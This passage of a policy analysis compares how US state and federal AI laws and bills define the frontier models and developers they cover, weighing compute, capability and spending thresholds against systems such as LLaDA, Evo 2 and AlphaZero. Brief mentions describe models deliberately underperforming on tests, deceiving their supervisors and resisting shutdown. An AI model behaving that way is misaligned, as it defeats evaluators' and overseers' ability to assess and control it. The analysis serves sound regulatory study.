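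The Department could recommend lowering the compute threshold in the definition of a frontier model or replacing it with something else. It can also recommend changing the definition of "frontier developer" to cover developers who are "themselves at the frontier", as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* records. That would let it address the odd case of a frontier model that has no frontier developer. But the review leaves out "foundation model", so the duty would not require the Department to notice if the library system fell outside the law because its data set was not broad.

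According to the copy at CounselStack, the law also requires the Department to consider factors including whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These closely match three considerations in the expert group's draft report, which Arnold and Bernardo praised. They wanted the group to add others, including how closely a measure tracks risk and how hard it is to evade. An operation count does well on these three statutory factors, so the Department may find it easier to recommend a new number than a new kind of test.

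Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, calls the law "designed to evolve". It mainly warns that cheaper computing and more investment will push more models over the threshold, so it presents the review partly as protection against "scope creep". Someone worried about a new architecture would want the review to look for dangerous systems that the law misses.

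#### New York and the federal bills

New York's amended RAISE Act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the office's rulemaking authority as broad and says it may add reporting or publication requirements. This gives the office more power over what covered companies must do than California's Department of Technology has. But the power to implement a statute does not usually include the power to rewrite its definitions. The office could perhaps clarify the term "broad data set", and a generous reading might cover a system like the library system. It would have much less room to interpret the figure of 10²⁶, which is already precise.

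The Obernolte–Trahan discussion draft follows California's approach. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, would have to make annual recommendations on key definitions, starting by 1 January 2028. The Secretary of Commerce could make rules about when a modification is "substantial" or "material", but only Congress could change the definitions.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary "increase", but not reduce, the amounts of revenue and AI spending that bring companies under the stricter duties, as it would for the compute threshold. The Under Secretary would review all the thresholds at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

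The ban on reductions can conflict with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary must aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If a more efficient architecture made a model trained with 10²⁵ operations dangerous, meeting those criteria would require a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary could not set. The Under Secretary might even be unable to undo an earlier increase. If the compute threshold were raised to 10²⁷ and smaller models later proved dangerous, returning it to 10²⁶ would not be an increase.

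The same bill is much more flexible about how to examine the models it covers. The independent organizations that assess the largest developers would have to plan how to keep their methods up to date as technology changes, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke an organization's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

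## The view that rules should test capability or the developer instead

A legislature could avoid most of these disputes by leaving training out of the definition. It could cover models based on what they can do, or companies based on how much they earn or spend on AI. Nobody would then have to decide whether a data set was broad or when a training run began. The federal government already has a capability test, but it is part of a voluntary scheme. Tests of the developer are also in force, but legislators have mostly used them alongside a description of the model, not in place of one.

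### The cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409

The order that President Trump signed in June 2026 does not mention training data, parameters or operations, and does not even define "AI model". Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and to design a voluntary scheme with developers. The procedure is roughly this:

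1. A developer asks the government whether a model qualifies. The model can still be under development.
2. Officials assess the model with the classified benchmarks.
3. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the military, decides whether to designate it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.
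4. The developer can give the government access to a designated model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and the two sides choose those partners together.

The partners get the model early to help make critical infrastructure more secure. The 30 days therefore come before this limited release, which may come well before the public release. The order also says that nothing in the section authorizes a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

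This test handles the imaginary systems from earlier sections well. The library system can break into a hospital's network, so it could qualify no matter how it learned to do so. The weather model can't hack anything, so its 2 × 10²⁶ operations are irrelevant. A small distilled model would qualify if it kept enough of the larger model's skill. Executive Order 14110 also considered dangerous capability, but a model had to meet four other conditions as well.

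The benchmark may be less neutral than the order, because a typical cyber test gives a model written instructions and lets it type commands, which suits a language model. A system that worked differently might do badly because the test didn't suit it. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it has this problem.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalized the framework, but it did not disclose how it would measure models (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains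 hidden*). The order requires a classified benchmarking process but does not require secrecy for the voluntary scheme around it.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt cheaper AI software. If so, officials would consider a model's developer and market position before testing its capabilities, and a cheap foreign model with excellent hacking skills would never be tested on the benchmark.

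According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview, and a coalition from the left and right wants the document published. Hale (2026) covers a lawsuit against federal agencies over the framework in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

It isn't entirely clear how voluntary the scheme is. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days while officials were still writing the scheme. A company deciding whether to take part knows that the government has other ways to apply pressure.

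### Objections to a classified threshold

A developer can use simple arithmetic to work out whether a planned model will exceed 10²⁶ operations, but it can't predict the result of the NSA's test that way. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn their own models' scores, but notes that developers without security clearance might not.

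This matters less while the scheme is voluntary, because a company that guesses wrong breaks no rule. If Congress attached fines to the same threshold, companies could justifiably complain that they could not tell what the law required. But secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok acknowledges, and it makes it harder for a developer to train a model to get a particular score.

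De Mooy suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the government published technical limits, such as encryption key lengths, so that companies knew when the rules applied, but kept its assessment methods secret. She would keep the classified AI tests and add a public screen based on computing or capability. If officials chose computing, the screen would be a compute threshold used as a first filter, much as defenders of such thresholds recommend.

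Another complaint, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director has too much control, both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision.

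The order's largest gap is that it tests only for cyber capabilities. A model could give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon, or deceive the people supervising it, and still be too poor at hacking to qualify. The 2023 order listed all three dangers. A cyber test may still catch some of these models, since general-purpose models tend to improve at many tasks together, but it would miss a specialized biological model. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

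### What capability tests can miss

A model's capability can't be tested before training begins. The order partly allows for this by letting developers submit unfinished models, and a company can test a model repeatedly during training. But those results still come too late for a company deciding whether to pay for the training run, which is why Anderljung and colleagues preferred to look at inputs.

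Tests can also miss abilities that a model already has. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack once in every hundred attempts, and testers let it try n times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they never see it succeed is:

P = 0.99ⁿ

If a model succeeds at an attack in 1% of attempts, testers who try it 20 times have about an 82% chance of seeing only failures, so they would probably conclude that the model can't carry out the attack. A criminal who ran the model 500 times would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can run more attempts, but each may take hours, and there are many possible attacks to try.

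The result also depends on how the testers use the model. More inference compute, better instructions or the right software tools can reveal abilities that a quick test misses, and users may discover them only after release. A model might also deliberately underperform in a test.

A capability rule would also need to require regular retesting of systems that keep learning. The library system might fail the cyber test at release, then write the missing program six months later. Continuous learning complicates a compute threshold too, but a developer can at least keep adding to the compute count.

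All this takes money and staff. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The NSA is in charge of the cyber benchmark and presumably has far more to spend. But if Congress also wanted to test for biological risks and loss of control, it would probably turn to a civilian body like the Commerce centre.

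### Banning superintelligence by ability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, makes the boldest use of a capability definition. It would permanently ban superintelligent systems and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill had little chance of passing Congress at the time.

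Published accounts of what the bill would ban differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a public summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a ban on any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. The definition quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. A model that was about as good as people at programming, law and medicine could be banned under the first wording but not the second. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

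*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the definition differently again. It lists abilities that include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. These abilities may be parts of a longer definition that the summaries simplified.

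None of these accounts mentions how a developer trained the system, so a new architecture would not change what they cover. But a ban on development has to work before the dangerous system exists. If a company can learn that a system exceeds human ability only by building and testing it, the company may already have broken the law by the time it gets the result. The pause on advanced AI would take effect earlier, but it would need a definition of "advanced" that doesn't depend on test results.

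Common Dreams reports that President Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. This may cause some confusion, because Congress could end up banning something with almost the same name as the technology the White House is promoting.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced a more modest bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill is largely about dangerous behaviour, such as a system interfering with a shutdown order, but it does not use behaviour or ability to define which systems it covers.

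The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The definition sets no requirements for data, generality or number of operations. It would not cover a company that kept a dangerous system for its own use.

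The bill's word "developed" covers more than "trained". The company in the earlier library example used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations on simulations and 5 × 10²⁵ on the program that learned from them. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, the learning alone would cost about $35 million and the whole project about $140 million. Because the simulations were part of developing the system, it would reach the bill's cost threshold. A much more efficient design could still fall below it.

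The bill gives officials more power to correct its definitions than any of the laws and bills compared in the previous section. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of the covered technology and the covered company within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. Since the factors to consider include the technology's capabilities, the Secretary could perhaps replace the cost test with a capability test without waiting for Congress to act.

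Some duties would still fit language models best. After a shutdown order, for example, a company would have to preserve the system's "model weights" and telemetry (the automatic records of its operation). Like SB 53's duties on weights, this requirement might not cover the library system's programs.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, propose organizing frontier AI regulation around the large companies that build the most powerful systems. A law might apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds a set amount. The company's duties would cover its activities as a whole, such as its security, internal controls and risk assessment. US bank regulation is somewhat similar, with the closest supervision for the banks with the most assets.

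Ball and Ramakrishnan compare company-level rules with two more familiar approaches. Rules about particular uses of AI can burden a great many ordinary businesses that only want to use it. Rules about models avoid that, but have the weaknesses they see in training compute. A company-level rule spares those businesses and does not need a new definition each time a developer changes its methods.

Regulating the developer can also address risks that don't come from a single model. A company might use several models together to automate its own research, or keep a powerful system internal for months. Thieves might steal its training methods but not its models. A rule that applies to the company can cover all of these cases without regulators first having to decide which model crossed a threshold.

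A spending test would cover the library system's developer if it spent enough on AI research and development, regardless of whether the system used self-supervision or broad data. But the law would still need to define AI research and development. If the term includes everything that uses machine learning, the rule will cover firms that spend heavily on self-driving cars, advertising or weather forecasts. If it includes only work on frontier AI, legislators will have to define frontier AI, and they may end up using self-supervision and broad data as criteria again.

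The simplest solution is to list the companies covered by name. The Trump administration has a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and membership doesn't depend on any description of a model. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027. A list avoids almost every problem of definition, but it leaves out any company that hasn't signed.

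### The veto and the California report

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller, specialized ones. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems can do and that could keep pace with the technology.

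This is a better argument for testing capability than for testing the developer. A small company can make a dangerous specialized model, and a rule based on a developer's spending would not cover it, for much the same reason SB 1047 would not have.

The experts Newsom then convened compared the options in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. They sorted thresholds into four types:

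- properties of the developer, such as the number of employees;
- the cost of making the model, including training compute;
- properties of the model, such as its results in risk evaluations;
- the model's impact, such as the number of people using it.

They generally advised against generic developer thresholds. They considered compute the most attractive measure of cost at the time, but thought it should be combined with other measures for most purposes. They found risk evaluations and observed impact promising but hard to use. For instance, a count of users is available only after release, and would miss a powerful system that a company used only internally.

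The report also advised lawmakers to choose a threshold that suits each rule's purpose. Headcount is a poor indicator of whether a company is building dangerous AI, but a company's size affects how much paperwork it can handle.

### Revenue and spending tiers

California's SB 53 uses a similar division. It uses the operation count to determine whether a company is a frontier developer, and revenue to determine how much the company must do. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller ones have lighter duties such as transparency reports.

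The FRONTIER Act has two higher tiers, for large and very large developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* puts the large tier at more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending, and the very large tier at more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The calculation includes affiliates and covers the previous 36 months, so $1 billion in spending averages about $333 million a year. Large developers would need an annual independent audit, and very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization.

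A company reaches these tiers only through a model, although they resemble the company-based approach. Under SB 53, revenue matters only if the company is the developer responsible for an AI model that qualifies as a foundation model and then as a frontier model. If a court decided that the library system was not trained on a broad data set, and the company had no other frontier model, the company would have no duties as a frontier developer, even with $50 billion in revenue. The same would be true under the FRONTIER Act, which has a similar test for the model.

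| Text | Test for the model | Test for the company | What it still assumes about development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | classified cyber benchmark | none in the order; the scheme is voluntary | nothing in the definition |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as summarized | superhuman ability, or ability to disempower humanity | none | nothing in the published summaries |
| AI Kill Switch Act | computing worth over $100 million used in development | at least $500 million in revenue from the technology | that powerful systems need expensive computing |
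| SB 53, large developers | foundation model and over 10²⁶ operations | over $500 million in revenue | everything in the frontier-model definition |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | foundation model and over 10²⁶ operations | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | everything in the frontier-model definition |

Even the FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on the frontier-model test. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The power applies only to a frontier developer's frontier models. If the library system did not qualify, the Secretary could not use this power to stop it, however strong the evidence that it was about to cause a disaster.

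### The small company with a dangerous model

Suppose a new company raises $900 million from investors, has no revenue yet and trains a very capable language model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In California it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to publish a transparency report but not a risk framework. The FRONTIER Act would also leave it in the lowest tier. Raising and spending another billion dollars would not change that, because the large tier requires revenue as well. Under a pure spending rule with a $1 billion limit, the company would have no duties until its spending passed that limit.

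Supporters of company-based rules can reply that a leading model has usually needed a lot of money, so few small companies are likely to build one. Legislators could also drop the revenue condition and count only spending, which would cover a rich laboratory with no customers. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already count affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid a rule by moving work into a small subsidiary.

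But that reply assumes that dangerous systems will remain expensive, as a compute threshold does. A spending test is slightly more robust because it can include salaries, data and failed experiments as well as the final training run. It would cover a rich company that found a much cheaper way to train a powerful model. If a small company found that method first, both tests could miss the resulting model, and only a capability test would have much chance of covering it.

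## Whether existing systems of other kinds meet the definitions

The library system and the weather model are imaginary, so anyone can adjust their features to suit an argument. Real systems are a better test. Five of them differ from the leading language models, each in its own way:

- LLaDA, a language model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right;
- V-JEPA 2, which learned from video;
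- Evo 2, which works with DNA;
- AlphaZero, which taught itself board games;
- the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that solves puzzles.

All five systems used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so none would have been a covered model under the final SB 1047 and none is a frontier model under SB 53. The remaining questions are whether each system fits the descriptions in the 2023 order and SB 53, and whether the rules would cover a much larger system made by the same method. SB 1047 is relevant only to the second question, because it had no description of data or generality. Applying the order to four of the five is hypothetical, because they appeared after President Trump revoked it.

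Developers often don't publish an operation count. In its guide *Estimation*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, prefers to count operations from the model's design and the amount of data. Where those details are missing, it estimates the total from the hardware. It estimates that chips achieve around 30–50% of their top speed in large training runs. The chip-based estimates below assume 40% and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

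### Three systems that predict hidden data

Researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group released LLaDA in February 2025. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model guesses all the missing ones at once. To answer a question, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, a method known as diffusion. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, so the formula 6ND gives about 1.1 × 10²³ operations.

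LLaDA still uses a transformer, but some other models do not. Falcon Mamba 7B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2024, has no attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh the other tokens in a passage. The institute trained it on 5.8 trillion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10²³ operations.

Neither model's unusual design affects how it is classified. Both clearly meet all three of SB 53's conditions, because they learned by self-supervision from a huge, mixed body of text and can write about almost anything. Like many ordinary transformers of the time, they have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they fall outside the order's description.

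Meta's V-JEPA 2 is less like a chatbot. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a training program that hides patches of a video clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers. A second network then predicts the numbers that a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces for the hidden patches. Since the model doesn't predict pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could guess, such as the exact position of each blade of grass.

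The training data included more than a million hours of video, and the largest encoder has about 1 billion parameters. Training it only on long, high-resolution clips would have taken one A100 chip roughly 60 years. The team used short, low-resolution clips for most of the run, which cut the time by a factor of 8.4, to about seven chip-years, or 3 × 10²² operations. They then froze the encoder and trained a further network of 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. With this network added, robot arms could pick up and move objects in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

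V-JEPA 2 is a "world model", a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. It uses transformers and fits the order's phrase about self-supervision as well as any chatbot does, although people often present world models as an alternative to language models. It doesn't meet the order's definition because it is too small and has no obvious dangerous ability.

Under SB 53, the video is surely a broad data set, and the model is adaptable. Assran and colleagues used it to recognize actions, to anticipate what a cook would do next and, with a language model attached, to answer questions about videos. It is less clear that the model is "designed for generality of output", because its encoder produces a list of numbers that is useless until another program interprets it. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this family of models as a move from "generative" to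 "predictive" self-supervised learning. A company could argue that a model that generates nothing has no general output. California could reply that the same numbers serve many purposes, and that its definition of an AI model requires only outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. California would probably win, though the phrase fits a chatbot much better.

Newer world models are still small by the order's standard. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a paper on scaling up world models for robots, lists V-JEPA 2.1 at 2 billion parameters, a fifth of the 10 billion that NTIA took as the minimum. V-JEPA 2.1 classifies images and videos about as well as its predecessor, but roughly halves the error in judging depth. The researchers suspect that such detailed visual information matters most for scaling robot models, even more than features associated with physical understanding. They note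 that the comparison isn't controlled, because the two models differ in size and training recipe.

Evo 2 is harder to classify, although its training is closer to a language model's. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released it with several partners in February 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, using about 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/45 of the order's main threshold but about 22 times its separate threshold for biological models.

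Evo 2 clearly meets the order's conditions on self-supervision and size. The other conditions are arguable. Its training data cover the whole tree of life but only one subject. The developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, which should make the model less dangerous. But the order also covers a model that someone could "easily" modify to perform dangerously, and it isn't clear whether further training on viral genomes would count as easy.

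SB 53 raises similar doubts. Scientists can use Evo 2 to judge whether a mutation is harmful or to design new genes. A biologist might consider these distinctive tasks, but a judge might see them all as work with DNA. It is also unclear whether the model has "generality of output", because it produces only sequences of four letters, though these can encode almost any living thing. In the law's opening findings, legislators associate AI, "including new advances in foundation models", with benefits such as advances in medicine. California could cite this as weak support for the view that a foundation model may have a scientific speciality, but the legislators didn't specify which models they meant.

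### AlphaZero and learning by self-play

AlphaZero had no collection of text, video or DNA. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game and let it play against itself, at first choosing moves at random. Before each move, a search program explored possible continuations, guided by a neural network's guesses about which moves were promising and who would win. Training then adjusted the network's parameters to reduce this quantity:

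l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game and v is the result the network predicted. The list π contains the probabilities that the search program assigned to the possible moves, and p contains the network's own probabilities. The last term keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. So the network learned to predict results and imitate its own search, which made the next search better. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program it played against, after four hours of training.

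The network was small. With 20 blocks, each with two layers of 256 filters, as in the earlier AlphaGo Zero, it would have about 24 million parameters. Generating the games took far more computing than learning from them. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to play and 64 second-generation ones to train the network. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), the chess run took about 44 million games and nine hours. The first-generation chips could do 9.2 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the total for playing was roughly:

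5,000 × 9.2 × 10¹³ × 32,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10²¹

By the same method, learning from the games took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, a fortieth as many as playing them. The chips that played the games used integer arithmetic, which the US thresholds count. A rule that counted only floating-point operations would have excluded nearly all of AlphaZero's training operations.

AlphaZero used no self-supervision in the usual sense and had far fewer parameters than the order's description requires. It doesn't meet SB 53's description either, because the chess version plays only chess. Silver and colleagues applied the same general training method to Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but they trained a separate model for each game, and the legal definitions apply to the model, not to the training method.

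### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, tested how well a network with only 7 million parameters could reason. The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a rough answer to a puzzle, repeatedly updates a set of internal notes, and then uses them to revise the answer. It can do this for up to 16 rounds. Its network has only two layers. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), a follow-up paper, describes the network as a stack of transformer blocks. The model is unusual in how often it reuses these blocks.

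The Tiny Recursive Model's best-known results are on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two or three examples and apply it to a new grid. On the public evaluation sets, the model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, scored 37.0% and 4.9%. A system built around xAI's Grok-4 had already reached 79.6% and 29.4%, so the Tiny Recursive Model's scores were remarkable for its size but never the highest. Its paper won the first-place paper award in the competition that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes.

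Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100 chips, or roughly 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 250,000 times as many.

The model learned from puzzles with known answers, which is ordinary supervised training. Jolicoeur-Martineau expanded a set of roughly 2,000 puzzles by swapping colours and by shifting, rotating or flipping the grids. The result is always a coloured grid, though the data could be called broad because every puzzle has its own rule. Other kinds of puzzle needed separate training. The version without attention solved 87.4% of a set of very hard Sudokus, but the same design solved none of the mazes in another test.

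The table shows which systems meet the two written descriptions, leaving aside the compute thresholds.

| System | Parameters | Training operations | 2023 order's description | SB 53's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ | no, too small | yes |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1 billion | 3 × 10²² | no, too small | probably |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | arguable | arguable |
| AlphaZero (chess) | about 24 million | 6 × 10²¹ | no | no |
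| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 4 × 10²⁰ | no | no |

### Is self-generated experience a "broad data set"?

Suppose a company used something like AlphaZero's method to train one network in thousands of different simulated workplaces. The network would have much in common with the library system and would easily meet SB 53's other two conditions. SB 53 would therefore cover it if experience from simulators counts as a "broad data set". The law does not define the phrase, and no court appears to have interpreted it since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Such experience probably does count if the simulators are varied enough, though some arguments for this are stronger than others.

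#### The ordinary meaning

AlphaZero's experience looks much like any other data set. Each position came with the search program's move probabilities and the final result of the game, and training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions. DeepMind could have saved these positions, and another team could have used them to train a similar network without playing any games. AI researchers also use the word "data" this way. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of trends in computing, says that data can be "either supervised data or interactive environments". The Federal Register text of the 2023 order defines machine learning as techniques that improve performance at a task "based on data", which implies that whatever a system learns comes from data.

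The company's best reply could be that a data "set" is something people assemble, whereas AlphaZero's games came from the network itself and changed as it improved. But language-model developers also train on text that models have written, and nobody seriously suggests that this exempts a chatbot from the law. The company would have a better case if its system learned from each moment's data and immediately discarded it, because the data would then be a stream and never a set.

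"Broad" has to mean varied, because otherwise any simulator could produce a broad data set just by running longer. A data set of forty-four million chess games is large but not varied. Anderljung and colleagues similarly proposed that broad data should cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. Data from thousands of different simulated workplaces would probably qualify, while data from one simulated computer network probably would not.

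#### The list of three conditions

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a foundation model must meet "all of the following" conditions, and a broad data set is one of the three. Courts generally try to give each listed condition some effect. If a data set counted as broad whenever it produced a general model, the data condition would add almost nothing, so the company could reasonably argue that a court should assess the data separately.

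This helps a company whose system became general after practising in one narrow simulator. It doesn't help much if the simulators were varied, because nothing in the list suggests that the data must come from outside the system. Even if the condition requires only varied experience, it still excludes the chess player and the puzzle solver.

#### The law's mention of reinforcement learning

Under SB 53, the count of operations includes those used for reinforcement learning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". California could argue that legislators would probably not have included reinforcement learning if they thought it involved no data.

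The argument is weaker than it first appears because the reinforcement learning in this sentence comes after a foundation model exists, and that model will have met the data condition through its pretraining text. Legislators could have decided to count the extra operations without considering whether practice alone produces a data set.

The company might go further and claim that the sentence treats reinforcement learning only as something developers do to a foundation model, not as a way to make one. But the law also counts "the original training run" without limiting it to any method, so a run consisting entirely of reinforcement learning could qualify, and the sentence helps California only slightly, if at all.

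#### The legislative history

California courts can look at a bill's history when its wording is unclear. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis for the final vote calls foundation or frontier models "the largest, most powerful AI systems being built today" and attributes their promise to their "broad capabilities". Senator Wiener's statement in the same document doesn't mention data and says the bill applies only to companies that have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. Nothing in the document suggests that anyone wanted to exempt a powerful general system because it learned by practising.

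A court should be careful with this evidence. Wiener's statement also says that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope, a power that legislators had already removed, so at least part of the statement describes an earlier draft. The committee also never explains "broad data set". The earlier analyses provide better evidence because they contrast language models with recommendation systems trained on small, specific data sets, which suggests that the condition was meant to exclude narrow systems.

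SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a judge might hesitate to penalize a company for its reading of an undefined phrase. The judge could reject that reading and still impose only a small penalty because the question was new.

### The same methods past the threshold

A system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would usually have more parameters as well as more training. If its developer increases both by the same factor, which is a rough rule for language models, the operations grow with the square of that factor. A model with N parameters that used C operations would then reach the threshold at about this size:

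N′ = N × √(10²⁶ / C)

This gives about 240 billion parameters for LLaDA, 270 billion for Evo 2 and 60 billion for V-JEPA 2, all above the order's minimum. It gives only about 3 billion for AlphaZero and 3.5 billion for the Tiny Recursive Model. The order's parameter minimum would therefore have excluded the two systems that do not learn by predicting hidden data, even after a training run as large as the threshold. These sizes are rough guides, because other methods may not follow the language-model rule.

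Self-play on that scale is plausible. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that immediately preceded AlphaZero, used about 300,000 times as much computing as AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012. OpenAI's figures for AlexNet put AlphaGo Zero's total at about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. Someone drafting a definition in 2017 might well have described self-play instead of self-supervision.

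There is less reason to expect a very large version of the Tiny Recursive Model. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers and roughly halved the repetitions, accuracy on the Sudoku test fell from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because there was too little data for the larger network. A developer would need much more varied data to make good use of 10²⁶ operations, and the result might be a different kind of system.

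For a self-play system, the answer also depends on which operations count. AlphaZero's chess run used about 40 operations to play games for every one it used to learn. If California counted only the learning operations, a system with the same ratio would need a total of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations to cross the threshold. California would have a stronger case for counting everything here than with the library system, because simulating a chessboard takes almost no computing. Nearly all of AlphaZero's playing operations went into running the network that DeepMind was training.

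The next table assumes that all relevant operations count and that each system has used more than 10²⁶ of them. SB 1047 also required the computing to cost more than $100 million, and the order also required dangerous capability. The extra row is for the hypothetical company that trains one network in many simulators.

| Larger version of | 2023 order's description | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
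| LLaDA | yes, if dangerous | yes, if costly enough | yes |
| V-JEPA 2 | yes, if dangerous | yes, if costly enough | probably |
| Evo 2 | arguable | yes, if costly enough | arguable |
| AlphaZero, one game | no | yes, if costly enough | no |
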